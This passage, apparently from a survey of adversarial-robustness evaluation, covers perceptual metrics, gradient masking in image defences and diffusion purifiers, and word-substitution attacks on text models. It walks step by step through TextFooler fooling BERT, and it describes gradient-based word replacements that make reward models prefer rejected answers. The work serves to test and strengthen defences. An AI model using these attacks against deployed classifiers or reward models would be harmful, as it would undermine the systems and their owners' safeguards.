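so a small perturbation can change the distance only slightly. The network learns to imitate DreamSim and then trains on human judgements. It agrees with people less often, 85.6% of the time, but still did so 72.2% of the time under a perturbation of size 2.

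The robustness that can be proved is much lower. The guarantee covers 11.2% of cases for perturbations of up to 108/255 (0.42), while an attack of size 0.5 leaves 82.9% agreement. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two. Training for a larger safety margin raises the guaranteed share to 23.5% but lowers ordinary agreement to 82.9%.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) got better results, but without a guarantee. They adversarially trained the image part of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and measured the distance between two images by the angle between their outputs. The table shows agreement with human judgements on NIGHTS when the APGD attack alters the reference image. R-CLIP is the most robust of their versions that had no further training on human judgements.

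| Measure | No attack | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, larger margin | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R-CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |

Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's clean accuracy, but here it raised agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3%. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. Their LipSim results for perturbations of size 3 are lower than the 61.8% originally reported. The ordinary agreement figures also differ slightly, so the two groups may not have tested identical networks.

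They also checked for gradient masking. Agreement fell to zero under large enough perturbations, further attack steps made little difference, and the gradient-free Square Attack succeeded only where the gradient attacks already had. The robustness is much weaker on Zhang and colleagues' patches, where R-CLIP's agreement falls from 74.1% to 26.8% under the ℓ∞ attack.

These tests cover small pixel changes that change a ranking, but not obvious changes that get a small distance under the measure. An attack like LPA could exploit those if its limit were set using R-CLIP. Croce and colleagues did not train a classifier on perturbations limited by the new distance, so their results don't show whether a more robust measure would make PAT's classifiers more robust.

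## Do human-looking gradients or restored images show that a defence is robust?

Researchers have overestimated the robustness of some defences because of how the images looked. If attacking a network produces changes that make sense to people, researchers may conclude that the network recognises objects as people do and is therefore hard to fool. They may also conclude that a defence has removed an attack because it turns the attacked picture back into a natural-looking one.

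### Gradients that look meaningful

Altering a photograph of a dog to raise an ordinary network's score for "cat" usually produces a grainy picture of the same dog, but with an adversarially trained network, the dog starts to look like a cat. A network has perceptually aligned gradients if following its gradient towards a class adds features that people associate with that class. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues were the first to report this property, which they found in adversarially trained networks. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) also reports it in networks that used randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input.

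*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that human-looking gradients come from robustness to changes that move an image off the data manifold. If those changes don't affect a network's output, its gradient has to point along the manifold, towards other realistic images.

Robust networks therefore tend to have aligned gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked images. They minimised

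$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\sum_{k}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_k(x),\ g(x,k)\big)\Big],$$

where $f_k$ is the network's score for class $k$, and $g(x,k)$ is a direction that should make $x$ look more like class $k$. The second term is zero when the two directions agree for every class.

The simplest choice for $g$ is the direction from $x$ to the average training image of class $k$, or to the most similar image of that class. A diffusion model gives a better choice. It learns to remove noise from images, and so learns which direction makes a noisy image more probable. Subtracting the model's direction for images in general from its direction for images of class $k$ leaves the part specific to that class.

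The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned to most similar image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned to class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
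| ℓ∞ adversarial | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Training for aligned gradients made these networks more robust. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients look more meaningful and increased robustness further, and adding the alignment term to TRADES raised its accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack from 43.54% to 45.78%. But the alignment term directly changes the gradients that most of AutoAttack's attacks follow, so an attack designed for these networks would be a useful further check.

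Even if the gains are real, they don't show that every network with aligned gradients is robust. Ganz and colleagues judge alignment by eye, because no accepted measure of it exists, and the robustness of their aligned networks varies threefold at the ℓ∞ limit. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) describes a direct counterexample in its review of earlier work. In a 2020 experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues adversarially trained networks against a weak attack and got aligned gradients with little or no robustness.

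A classifier can have a human-looking gradient without being robust. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish a white square on a black background, the positive class, from an entirely black picture, the negative class. It averages the brightness of the pixels where the square would be and labels the picture positive if the average is above 0.98. It labels both pictures correctly. Its gradient has exactly the shape of the square, and following the gradient downwards erases the square, as a person would to make the picture negative. But darkening the square by 8/255, or about 0.03, lowers the average to 0.97 and changes the label, although anyone can still see the square. Robustness depends on how far the image can move in any direction before the label changes, which the gradient's appearance doesn't show.

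### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence based on the idea that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. The paper calls this the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis.

The first gives the network several versions of each picture at once. The defence makes copies of a CIFAR picture, shrinks them from 32 pixels across to 16, 8 and 4, enlarges them to full size, and stacks them with the original, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of 3. It also adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The small, involuntary movements of the human eye inspired this design.

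The second part takes predictions from the network's intermediate layers as well as its last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and found that an attack on the last layer left most of the others nearly as accurate as before. Attacks on early layers also rarely fooled later ones. Fooling many layers at once should therefore be harder than fooling one.

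The third part, CrossMax, combines the layers' scores so that no single layer can decide the result. Suppose two layers score ("dog", "car") as (3, 1) and (4, 1), and an attack has pushed a third layer's scores to (0, 12). A plain average would be 2.3 for "dog" and 4.7 for "car", and would wrongly pick "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which gives (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−12, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which is 0 for both classes here. Finally, it takes the $k$-th highest score for each class. With $k=2$, "dog" gets 0 and "car" gets −2, so the answer is "dog". The released code uses $k=3$ and combines many more layers.

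The best version combined three of these networks and used no adversarial training. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, its reported accuracy under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences was 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78.13% and 51.28%. The best models then on the RobustBench leaderboard had 73.71% and 42.67%.

These figures were uncertain even before anyone designed a stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 results come from 128 images, so their standard error is about four points. The same tables list lower accuracies for the individual attacks within AutoAttack, down to 68.75% and 37.32% for the version without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan apparently got the higher figures by passing the attacked images through the network again with fresh noise. This is a reasonable way to estimate a randomised defence's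 average accuracy, but by the lower figures, the version without adversarial training falls well short of the CIFAR-100 record.

### What each step of the stronger attack contributed

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, explain why the defence looked promising. When an attacker starts from a blank image and changes it without limit to maximise the "cat" score, cat-like features appear. This suggested that the gradients were useful to an attacker and that masking was not a problem.

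The defence, trained with its official code, kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. However, a plot of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes throughout. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother but left a large local minimum. The original evaluation also passed only 60% of a test that checks whether an attack finds adversarial examples planted in advance.

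They then built a stronger attack in steps. The figures below are accuracies on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over the random choices (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging, another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
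| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD was already a stronger attack than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps partly averaged out the randomness. Images made by attacking a version of the defence with a simple mean in place of CrossMax lowered the real defence's accuracy by another 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. They fooled the real defence more often than images made by attacking it directly, so CrossMax was masking the gradients.

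Averaging the gradient over several random draws removed three to five points. The last set of changes increased the averaging to as many as 100 draws and replaced cross-entropy with a loss that compares class scores. Together, these changes removed 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100, but the results don't show how much each one contributed.

The second attack was a version of APGD that used the same transfer and averaging. It started with three times the allowed perturbation, which makes promising directions easier to find, and gradually shrank the perturbation to the allowed limit. It reached 13.8% and 15.9%. Because the two attacks were built differently but gave similar results, it is less likely that a quirk of one of them caused the low figures.

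The remaining accuracy is above the 0% of an undefended network but far below that of good adversarially trained networks. This figure is for single networks, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the larger models behind their highest figures. Those higher figures have therefore not been tested in the same way, though they depend on the same masked gradients.

### An error in the first re-evaluation

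An earlier version of the re-evaluation contained a bug that made the defence look weaker than it was. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. After $k$ stages, a pixel value could differ from the original by up to $k$ times the limit, and some perturbations were ten times the limit. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on true robustness only if the attack stays within the perturbation set, so the first version's figures were not valid upper bounds.

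Fort found the error and documented it in the 2025 note that also describes a lecture audience misreading two attacked images. Zhang and colleagues corrected their attack and withdrew the claims that depended on the bug. They also added the APGD results, which Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had obtained independently. In the corrected version, one program saves the final images and a separate program checks them against the original data and the defence. The defence kept some robustness under the corrected attack, but the conclusion that AutoAttack had greatly overstated its robustness still held.

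The corrected attack still produced some changes that make sense to people, such as a cat turning into a dog, while others looked like noise. Some of the attacked images may therefore no longer show their original class, which would make the table's figures too low.

### Why the attacks looked human-like

Using several resolutions probably explains much of the human-looking appearance. The gradient with respect to the original image sums the contributions of all four copies, and the contributions of the coarse copies vary smoothly over large blocks of pixels. Smooth changes look more like shapes and less like noise.

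Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves showed that a network doesn't have to be robust to produce recognisable images. They wrote a perturbation as a sum of changes at different resolutions, optimised it against ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP models, and got recognisable pictures of the chosen class. Croce and colleagues' tests of similarity measures showed that CLIP has hardly any resistance to small perturbations.

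ME-Net, an earlier defence, preprocesses images with matrix estimation, which reconstructs a table of numbers from incomplete or noisy entries. According to Zhang and colleagues, attacks on ME-Net also produced meaningful-looking changes, but an adaptive attack showed that its robustness on CIFAR-10 was low.

### Restoring the image before classifying it

A purification defence restores a picture $x$ with a model $g$, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier $f$, so its output is $f(g(x))$. The defence can fail even if $g$ always produces natural-looking images, which seem free of the perturbation. The classifier can still misclassify some of these images, and an attacker who knows $g$ can choose a perturbation that makes $g$ produce one of them.

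Defense-GAN and PixelDefend both failed Athalye and colleagues' adaptive tests. Some of the images produced by Defense-GAN's own generator were adversarial examples. PixelDefend moves the input towards a more probable image, using an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from those before it. It kept little of its reported accuracy in these tests.

Stopping attacks that were not designed for the purifier is weak evidence of robustness, because ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* that just converting attacked images back to the whole-number colour values of an ordinary image file restored accuracy to 38.25%.

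DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, purifies with a diffusion model. It first adds random noise $z$ to the possibly attacked picture $x+\delta$:

$$x' = \sqrt{a}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-a}\;z.$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the input remains after the noise is added. The noise is supposed to hide the perturbation, so that the model removes both.

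Hiding a perturbation takes more noise than its size in a single pixel value suggests. Suppose $a = 0.9$ and the attack moves each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values up or down by 8/255. The noise in each value has a standard deviation of 0.32, about ten times the perturbation there. But the noise varies independently from value to value, so it mostly cancels out when measured along the direction of the perturbation. In that direction, the attack moves the picture by 1.65 and the noise typically moves it by 0.32, so the perturbation is still about five times as strong as the noise.

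Adding much more noise removes the perturbation, but it also removes the object. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically alike as the noise grows. The proof does not guarantee that the restored image belongs to the original class, and a noisy image of a dog can be restored as a convincing image of a cat.

### Correcting the gradients of diffusion purifiers

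Diffusion purifiers are hard to test because an attack has to compute gradients through up to several hundred denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation to approximate the gradient. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim showed in 2023 that testing with these approximate gradients can overstate robust accuracy. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Lee and Kim instead attacked a shorter version of the denoising process, with fewer and larger steps, so that they could compute the whole gradient. They combined this with PGD and averaging over the random noise.

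According to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), Lee and Kim also proposed an improved purifier but tested it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure. In a small test on ImageNet, Räber and colleagues reduced the improved purifier's accuracy to about 20% with perturbations limited to 8/255.

Results still depend heavily on the choice of attack. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked a fast diffusion purifier that uses only three denoising steps, then tried the resulting images on other purifiers placed in front of the same undefended ResNet-50. The table gives the remaining accuracy on ImageNet-style pictures for DiffPure and for a simple filter that averages neighbouring pixels. The perturbation limit was 4/255, except for DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues that limits the LPIPS distance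 instead.

| Attack | Averaging filter | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 68.6% | 94.0% |
| BPDA, treating the purifier as doing nothing on the backward pass | 22.4% | 84.2% |
| DiffBreak | 31.2% | 47.0% |
| PGD through the fast purifier, with averaging | 5.8% | 36.4% |

An evaluator who used only BPDA would conclude that DiffPure was highly robust. BPDA works well on the filter, whose output closely resembles its input. DiffPure changes even clean pictures considerably, so BPDA gets poor gradients by treating it as doing nothing. The last attack used no information from DiffPure itself, yet it reduced accuracy by another 48 points.

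That attack fooled the eight purifiers in the study 79.5% of the time on average. (Wang and colleagues give 80.4% because their average includes the classifier with no purifier.) The shared classifier makes transfer easier, but it doesn't explain the result, because images made by attacking the averaging filter fooled the same classifier behind DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

### Compression and realistic detail

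Lossy compression can also serve as a purifier, because it discards fine detail that may include the perturbation. Räber and colleagues tested several learned compression models in front of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and distinguished gradient masking from what seems to be real robustness.

They distinguish distortion (how far a restored image is from its original) from realism (how closely restored images as a group resemble natural ones). When the texture of some leaves has been lost, a highly realistic model generates plausible new leaves, while a less realistic one produces a blur. One model, CRDR, has a setting that controls realism, so they could vary it within a single network.

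The table shows accuracy after ten PGD steps at 4/255. In the last two columns, the attack uses BPDA and substitutes for the compression model either a function that returns its input unchanged or a network trained to imitate the model.

| Compression model | Clean | Its own gradients | Substitute: does nothing | Substitute: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
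| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. It seems completely immune to attacks that use its own gradients, but almost completely vulnerable to those that use the imitation's. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's own gradients with random noise, the attack did no worse, so those gradients had been useless to the attacker.

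The strongest attack on CRDR at this limit used its own gradients. CRDR kept more accuracy with high realism than with low realism under all the attacks, and high realism did not make the loss surface rougher. Both versions had a much rougher loss surface than the classifier alone, so each may mask gradients to some extent, but masking doesn't seem to explain the difference in accuracy between them.

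The effect is limited, however. With 400 attack steps instead of 10, accuracy at 4/255 fell to 19.22% with high realism and 7.68% with low realism. Most of the drop came in the first 100 steps, which suggests that more steps of the same attack would not lower accuracy much further. High realism also improves clean accuracy, but that explains only part of its advantage, because the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy under the long attack while the low-realism version kept 17%. At 8/255, the accuracies were only 6.46% and 1.52%.

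Realistic restoration can therefore make an attack harder without making the classifier safe. Adding CRDR to 11 leading RobustBench models, which were already robust, lowered the accuracy of every one. Räber and colleagues had also found earlier that compressing an image repeatedly gives good protection. They revised that finding because attacking through fewer rounds of compression showed that most of the protection came from masking.

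### How researchers tested purifiers in 2026

Purifiers published in 2026 were tested better than DiffPure originally was, but their headline figures don't always come from the strongest test. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that hides patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. Adversarial noise makes these reconstructions much worse, so the defence adjusts the input in small steps to reduce the reconstruction error, then classifies the result.

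They attacked it with 200 steps of PGD, computing exact gradients and averaging 20 random draws per step. They chose this attack because earlier studies had found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. But they used AutoAttack on both defences when they compared theirs with adversarial training. For each dataset, the table shows their best purifier under each attack and the best adversarially trained network in their comparison, all at 8/255.

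| Data | Purifier, AutoAttack | Purifier, PGD with averaging | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.83% | 62.13% | 63.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.13% | 29.91% | 35.65% |
| SVHN | 66.12% | 55.90% | 61.85% |

Under AutoAttack, the purifier is more accurate than adversarial training on all three datasets, but it is less accurate on all three under the stronger PGD attack. The comparison should use the lower figures, which don't support the claim that the purifier is more robust. It is still a large improvement on DiffPure, which scored 42.20% on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of PGD attack.

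Nguyen and colleagues made their purifier, NADD, easier to test by using a diffusion model that needs fewer than 38 steps, so an attacker can compute full gradients through the defence. NADD adds much more noise than DiffPure does, and keeps the object recognisable by pulling the restored image towards a point a short distance from the input. It scored 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. The top adversarially trained network on RobustBench scores 59.68% at the same limit, although Nguyen and colleagues call their result a record for both purification and adversarial training.

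They also say that NADD does not rely on obfuscated gradients. Yet they conjecture that the extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks that depend upon estimates from the diffusion model", which comes close to describing stochastic gradient masking. Their attacks averaged 20 random draws per step. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept improving up to about 100 draws. Testing NADD with more draws would show whether its noise removes perturbations or mainly interferes with the attack.

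## What happens in text, where plausible changes are word substitutions?

Every pixel in a photograph can change by an invisible amount, but a sentence is made of discrete words. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts can always be told apart. Limiting the number of changed words doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives, because one word can reverse it. In one of their examples, an attack on a film review replaced "riveting" with "baffling".

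Researchers therefore usually build the perturbation set from lists of synonyms. If $S(w)$ contains the word $w$ and its allowed substitutes, the set for a text $w_1,\dots,w_N$ is

$$\{(w_1',\dots,w_N') : w_i' \in S(w_i)\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

The lists of allowed substitutes often come from word embeddings, which represent each word as a series of numbers so that words with similar uses are close together. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), for example, uses the nearest words within a fixed distance.

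The set of altered texts is finite but far too large to check in full. Yoo and Qi (2021) note in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that $N$ words with $M$ substitutes each give $(M+1)^N-1$ altered texts. For 20 words with 50 substitutes each, that is about $10^{34}$.

### An attack on one sentence

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which *destroR* (2025) still lists as a standard baseline. TextFooler has access only to the classifier's output probabilities. In the example below, a classifier correctly labels the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. The probabilities and candidate words are hypothetical.

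1. **Rank the words.** The attack deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of "negative" falls. Suppose the score for "negative" exceeds the score for "positive" by 4, which gives a probability of 98.2%. Deleting "film" cuts the gap to 1 and the probability to 73.1%. Deleting "skip" cuts them to 2 and 88.1%, and deleting "cd" to 3.5 and 97.1%. "Film" ranks first. The attack ignores function words such as "the".
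2. **Propose substitutes.** It looks up as many as 50 of the nearest words to "film", using embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. They might include "films", "movie", "cinema" and "shoot".
3. **Filter them.** It drops "shoot" if that is a different part of speech. It then compares the sentences before and after each substitution using a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and drops substitutes that change the result too much.
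4. **Query the classifier.** If any remaining substitute changes the label, the attack returns the one whose sentence is most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the probability most and moves on to "skip".

Morris and colleagues found that changing "film" to "films" made BERT, a pretrained language model further trained on film reviews, label this review positive.

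On one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and needed 166 queries per review on average. On IMDB's much longer reviews, it reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. This is partly because TextFooler's published algorithm compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original, so small changes in meaning can add up.

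They then tightened the filters until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and used a grammar checker to reject substitutions that introduced errors. On five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word filter mattered most. On the one-sentence reviews, removing it raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also found that stricter similarity limits sharply reduced TextFooler's success.

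A poor search within the filtered set doesn't seem to explain the low success rates. A genetic algorithm that made over 4,000 queries per review succeeded on 12.0% of the one-sentence reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, which made 27. But the strict filters probably reject some harmless substitutions, and they exclude most paraphrases, so BERT may still make many errors on plausible changes outside the set.

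Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine attacks with 378 readers, who judged over 3,000 short reviews. Readers gave the correct label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. They suspected that a computer had altered 21.43% of the originals and 60.33% of the altered texts.

Readers correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, close to the figure for originals, but only 55.4% of those from BAE and CLARE, where guessing would give 50%. BAE and CLARE choose substitutes with a language model that predicts which words fit the context, and in a review "good" and "bad" often fit equally well. Although TextFooler's texts mostly kept their label, readers suspected that 61.5% of them had been altered. These averages may not reflect what the attacks typically produce, because Dyrmishi and colleagues included equal numbers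 of lightly and heavily altered texts.

People also find it difficult to fool a classifier by replacing words without changing a review's sentiment. When volunteers tried this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), other people judged that only 58% of the attempts that fooled the classifier had kept the original sentiment.

Accuracy under a loosely filtered attack can understate a classifier's robustness to plausible changes, because some substitutions change the text's meaning and the classifier's new label is correct but counted as an error. If the search fails to find plausible substitutions that would cause real errors, accuracy overstates robustness. Both problems can occur in the same test.

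### Training on substitutions or on shifted embeddings

One way to defend a text classifier is to train it on real altered sentences. Yoo and Qi's method, A2T, minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y) + L(\theta,x_{\mathrm{adv}},y),$$

where $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is a text from a faster version of TextFooler. Instead of deleting words one at a time, A2T ranks them all at once by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding. It also uses a smaller sentence encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Even so, A2T attacks only about 20% of the training texts, and does so once per pass through the data rather than at every training step.

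A2T reduced the success rate of its own attack by up to 70%. A BERT trained with A2T also correctly labelled over 70% of the IMDB and Yelp reviews that had fooled an ordinary BERT. The second test is weak, because the attacker had altered those reviews to fool the ordinary model and did not search for changes that would fool the trained one.

The alternative is ordinary norm-bounded adversarial training, applied to word embeddings instead of pixels. PGD searches for the most damaging shift of a text's embeddings within a limit $\varepsilon$. The shifted embeddings almost never match actual words, so the model trains on inputs that no attacker could type.

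In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared both approaches on BERT. Their attacks could change at most 30% of the words in AG News, a set of short news items, and 10% in IMDB. FreeLB is a variant of PGD training, and FreeLB++ is their own version of FreeLB.

| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
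| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 93.2% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

FreeLB++ removes the limit $\varepsilon$ and takes 10 or 30 steps, so only the number and size of the steps limit the shift. Larger shifts also helped plain PGD, whose accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 21.8% to 45.2% when $\varepsilon$ increased from 0.01 to 1. A shift of 0.01 is probably too small to imitate replacing a word.

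Some defences train within the region spanned by the embeddings of a word's synonyms, and their results depend heavily on which synonyms they use. One of them, DNE, kept 44.9% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler when it trained with the attacker's synonym lists, but 28.7% with different ones. A real attacker wouldn't share its lists with the defender, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

A more recent comparison favours training on real word substitutions for some models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. An attack that used gradients to choose word replacements made a rejected answer outscore the preferred one in 95.3% of cases. Training on such replacements cut this to 68.3%, while PGD on embeddings cut it only to 92.7%. For models that retrieve documents,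 the two methods gave similar results. Tamber and colleagues used a single PGD step, whereas FreeLB++ used at least ten, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their attacks could make up to 512 successive edits, far more than a plausible substitution would involve. They allowed this many because smaller limits made the models look more robust than they were.

Developers also use embedding-space training to make large language models more resistant to harmful requests, because searching embeddings takes much less computation than searching text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a reason it helps against attacks in real text. For a simplified model, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the embedding shifts used in training get larger. But in *SecPO* (2026), which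 concerns malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, none of six embedding-space configurations improved on training with actual text.

### How extreme confidence hides errors

Li and colleagues noticed that some defences seemed much more robust when their scores were hidden. SAFER classifies many randomly altered copies of a text. Under TextFooler on AG News, it kept 31.8% accuracy when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it took a majority vote. The votes were nearly unanimous, so most substitutions had no visible effect on the output, and the attack had no way to identify the useful ones.

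A single classifier can produce the same effect by being too confident. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this by dividing a trained classifier's scores $l_c$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

$$P(c\mid x;T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}.$$

A low temperature pushes the highest probability towards 1, and a high temperature makes the probabilities of all the classes nearly equal. Neither changes which class is most probable, so the classifier makes the same errors at every temperature.

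In the review of the soundtrack CD, the gap between the two scores was 4, and deleting "film", "skip" or "cd" reduced it to 1, 2 and 3.5 respectively. With $T = 0.05$, these gaps become 80, 20, 40 and 70. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gap above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1, so every deletion appears to have no effect and TextFooler has no basis for ranking the words. It can still find a single substitution that changes the label, but if several are needed, it can't measure whether the first one helped.

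The same rounding stopped PGD when the two-input classifier's score was multiplied by 60. TextFooler uses no gradients, but it still estimates how sensitive the probability is to each word by changing the word and measuring the effect. Raina and colleagues compared the attack's word rankings before and after they lowered the temperature, and found an average correlation of only 0.29. With two classes, exact arithmetic would give the same ranking at any temperature, so rounding is the likely cause of the difference.

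Extreme confidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues adapted an adversarial training method called DDi-AT to text. The method rescales every weight update to the same length. Training with this method gave an average confidence of 99.97% on clean reviews, compared with 97.08% for ordinary training. Adding the rescaling to ordinary training had the same effect, presumably because the updates stay large even when the loss is almost zero, so the scores keep growing.

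An attacker can undo this by choosing a temperature that makes the classifier's probabilities match its accuracy on a set of labelled texts. The attacker then searches for adversarial examples on the rescaled classifier and submits them to the original. The table shows results for DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on one-sentence reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. PWWS is another word-substitution attack, and ASCC trains within the region spanned by synonyms.

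| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextFooler, rescaled | PWWS | PWWS, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, low temperature at test time | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, equal-length updates | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| PGD on embeddings | 88.2% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
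| PGD, equal-length updates | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| ASCC, equal-length updates | 87.8% | 54.3% | 15.1% | 64.0% | 23.5% |

DDi-AT seemed to triple robust accuracy under TextFooler, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the model's scores were rescaled. PGD training without equal-length updates gave a small gain that survived rescaling. Raina and colleagues also found no illusory gain in standard FreeLB, but they did not test FreeLB++. Li and colleagues did not rescale scores in their benchmark, so FreeLB++'s large lead still needs this check.

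Low confidence also interfered with the attacks, though less. At a very high temperature, accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Matching confidence to accuracy barely helped the attacker here. To lower accuracy to 22.0%, Raina and colleagues had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best.

The same pattern appeared with BERT and the related model RoBERTa, and on two other datasets, though the size of the effect varied. Lowering the temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8% on AG News, but only from 5.8% to 16.6% on a set of tweets labelled by emotion.

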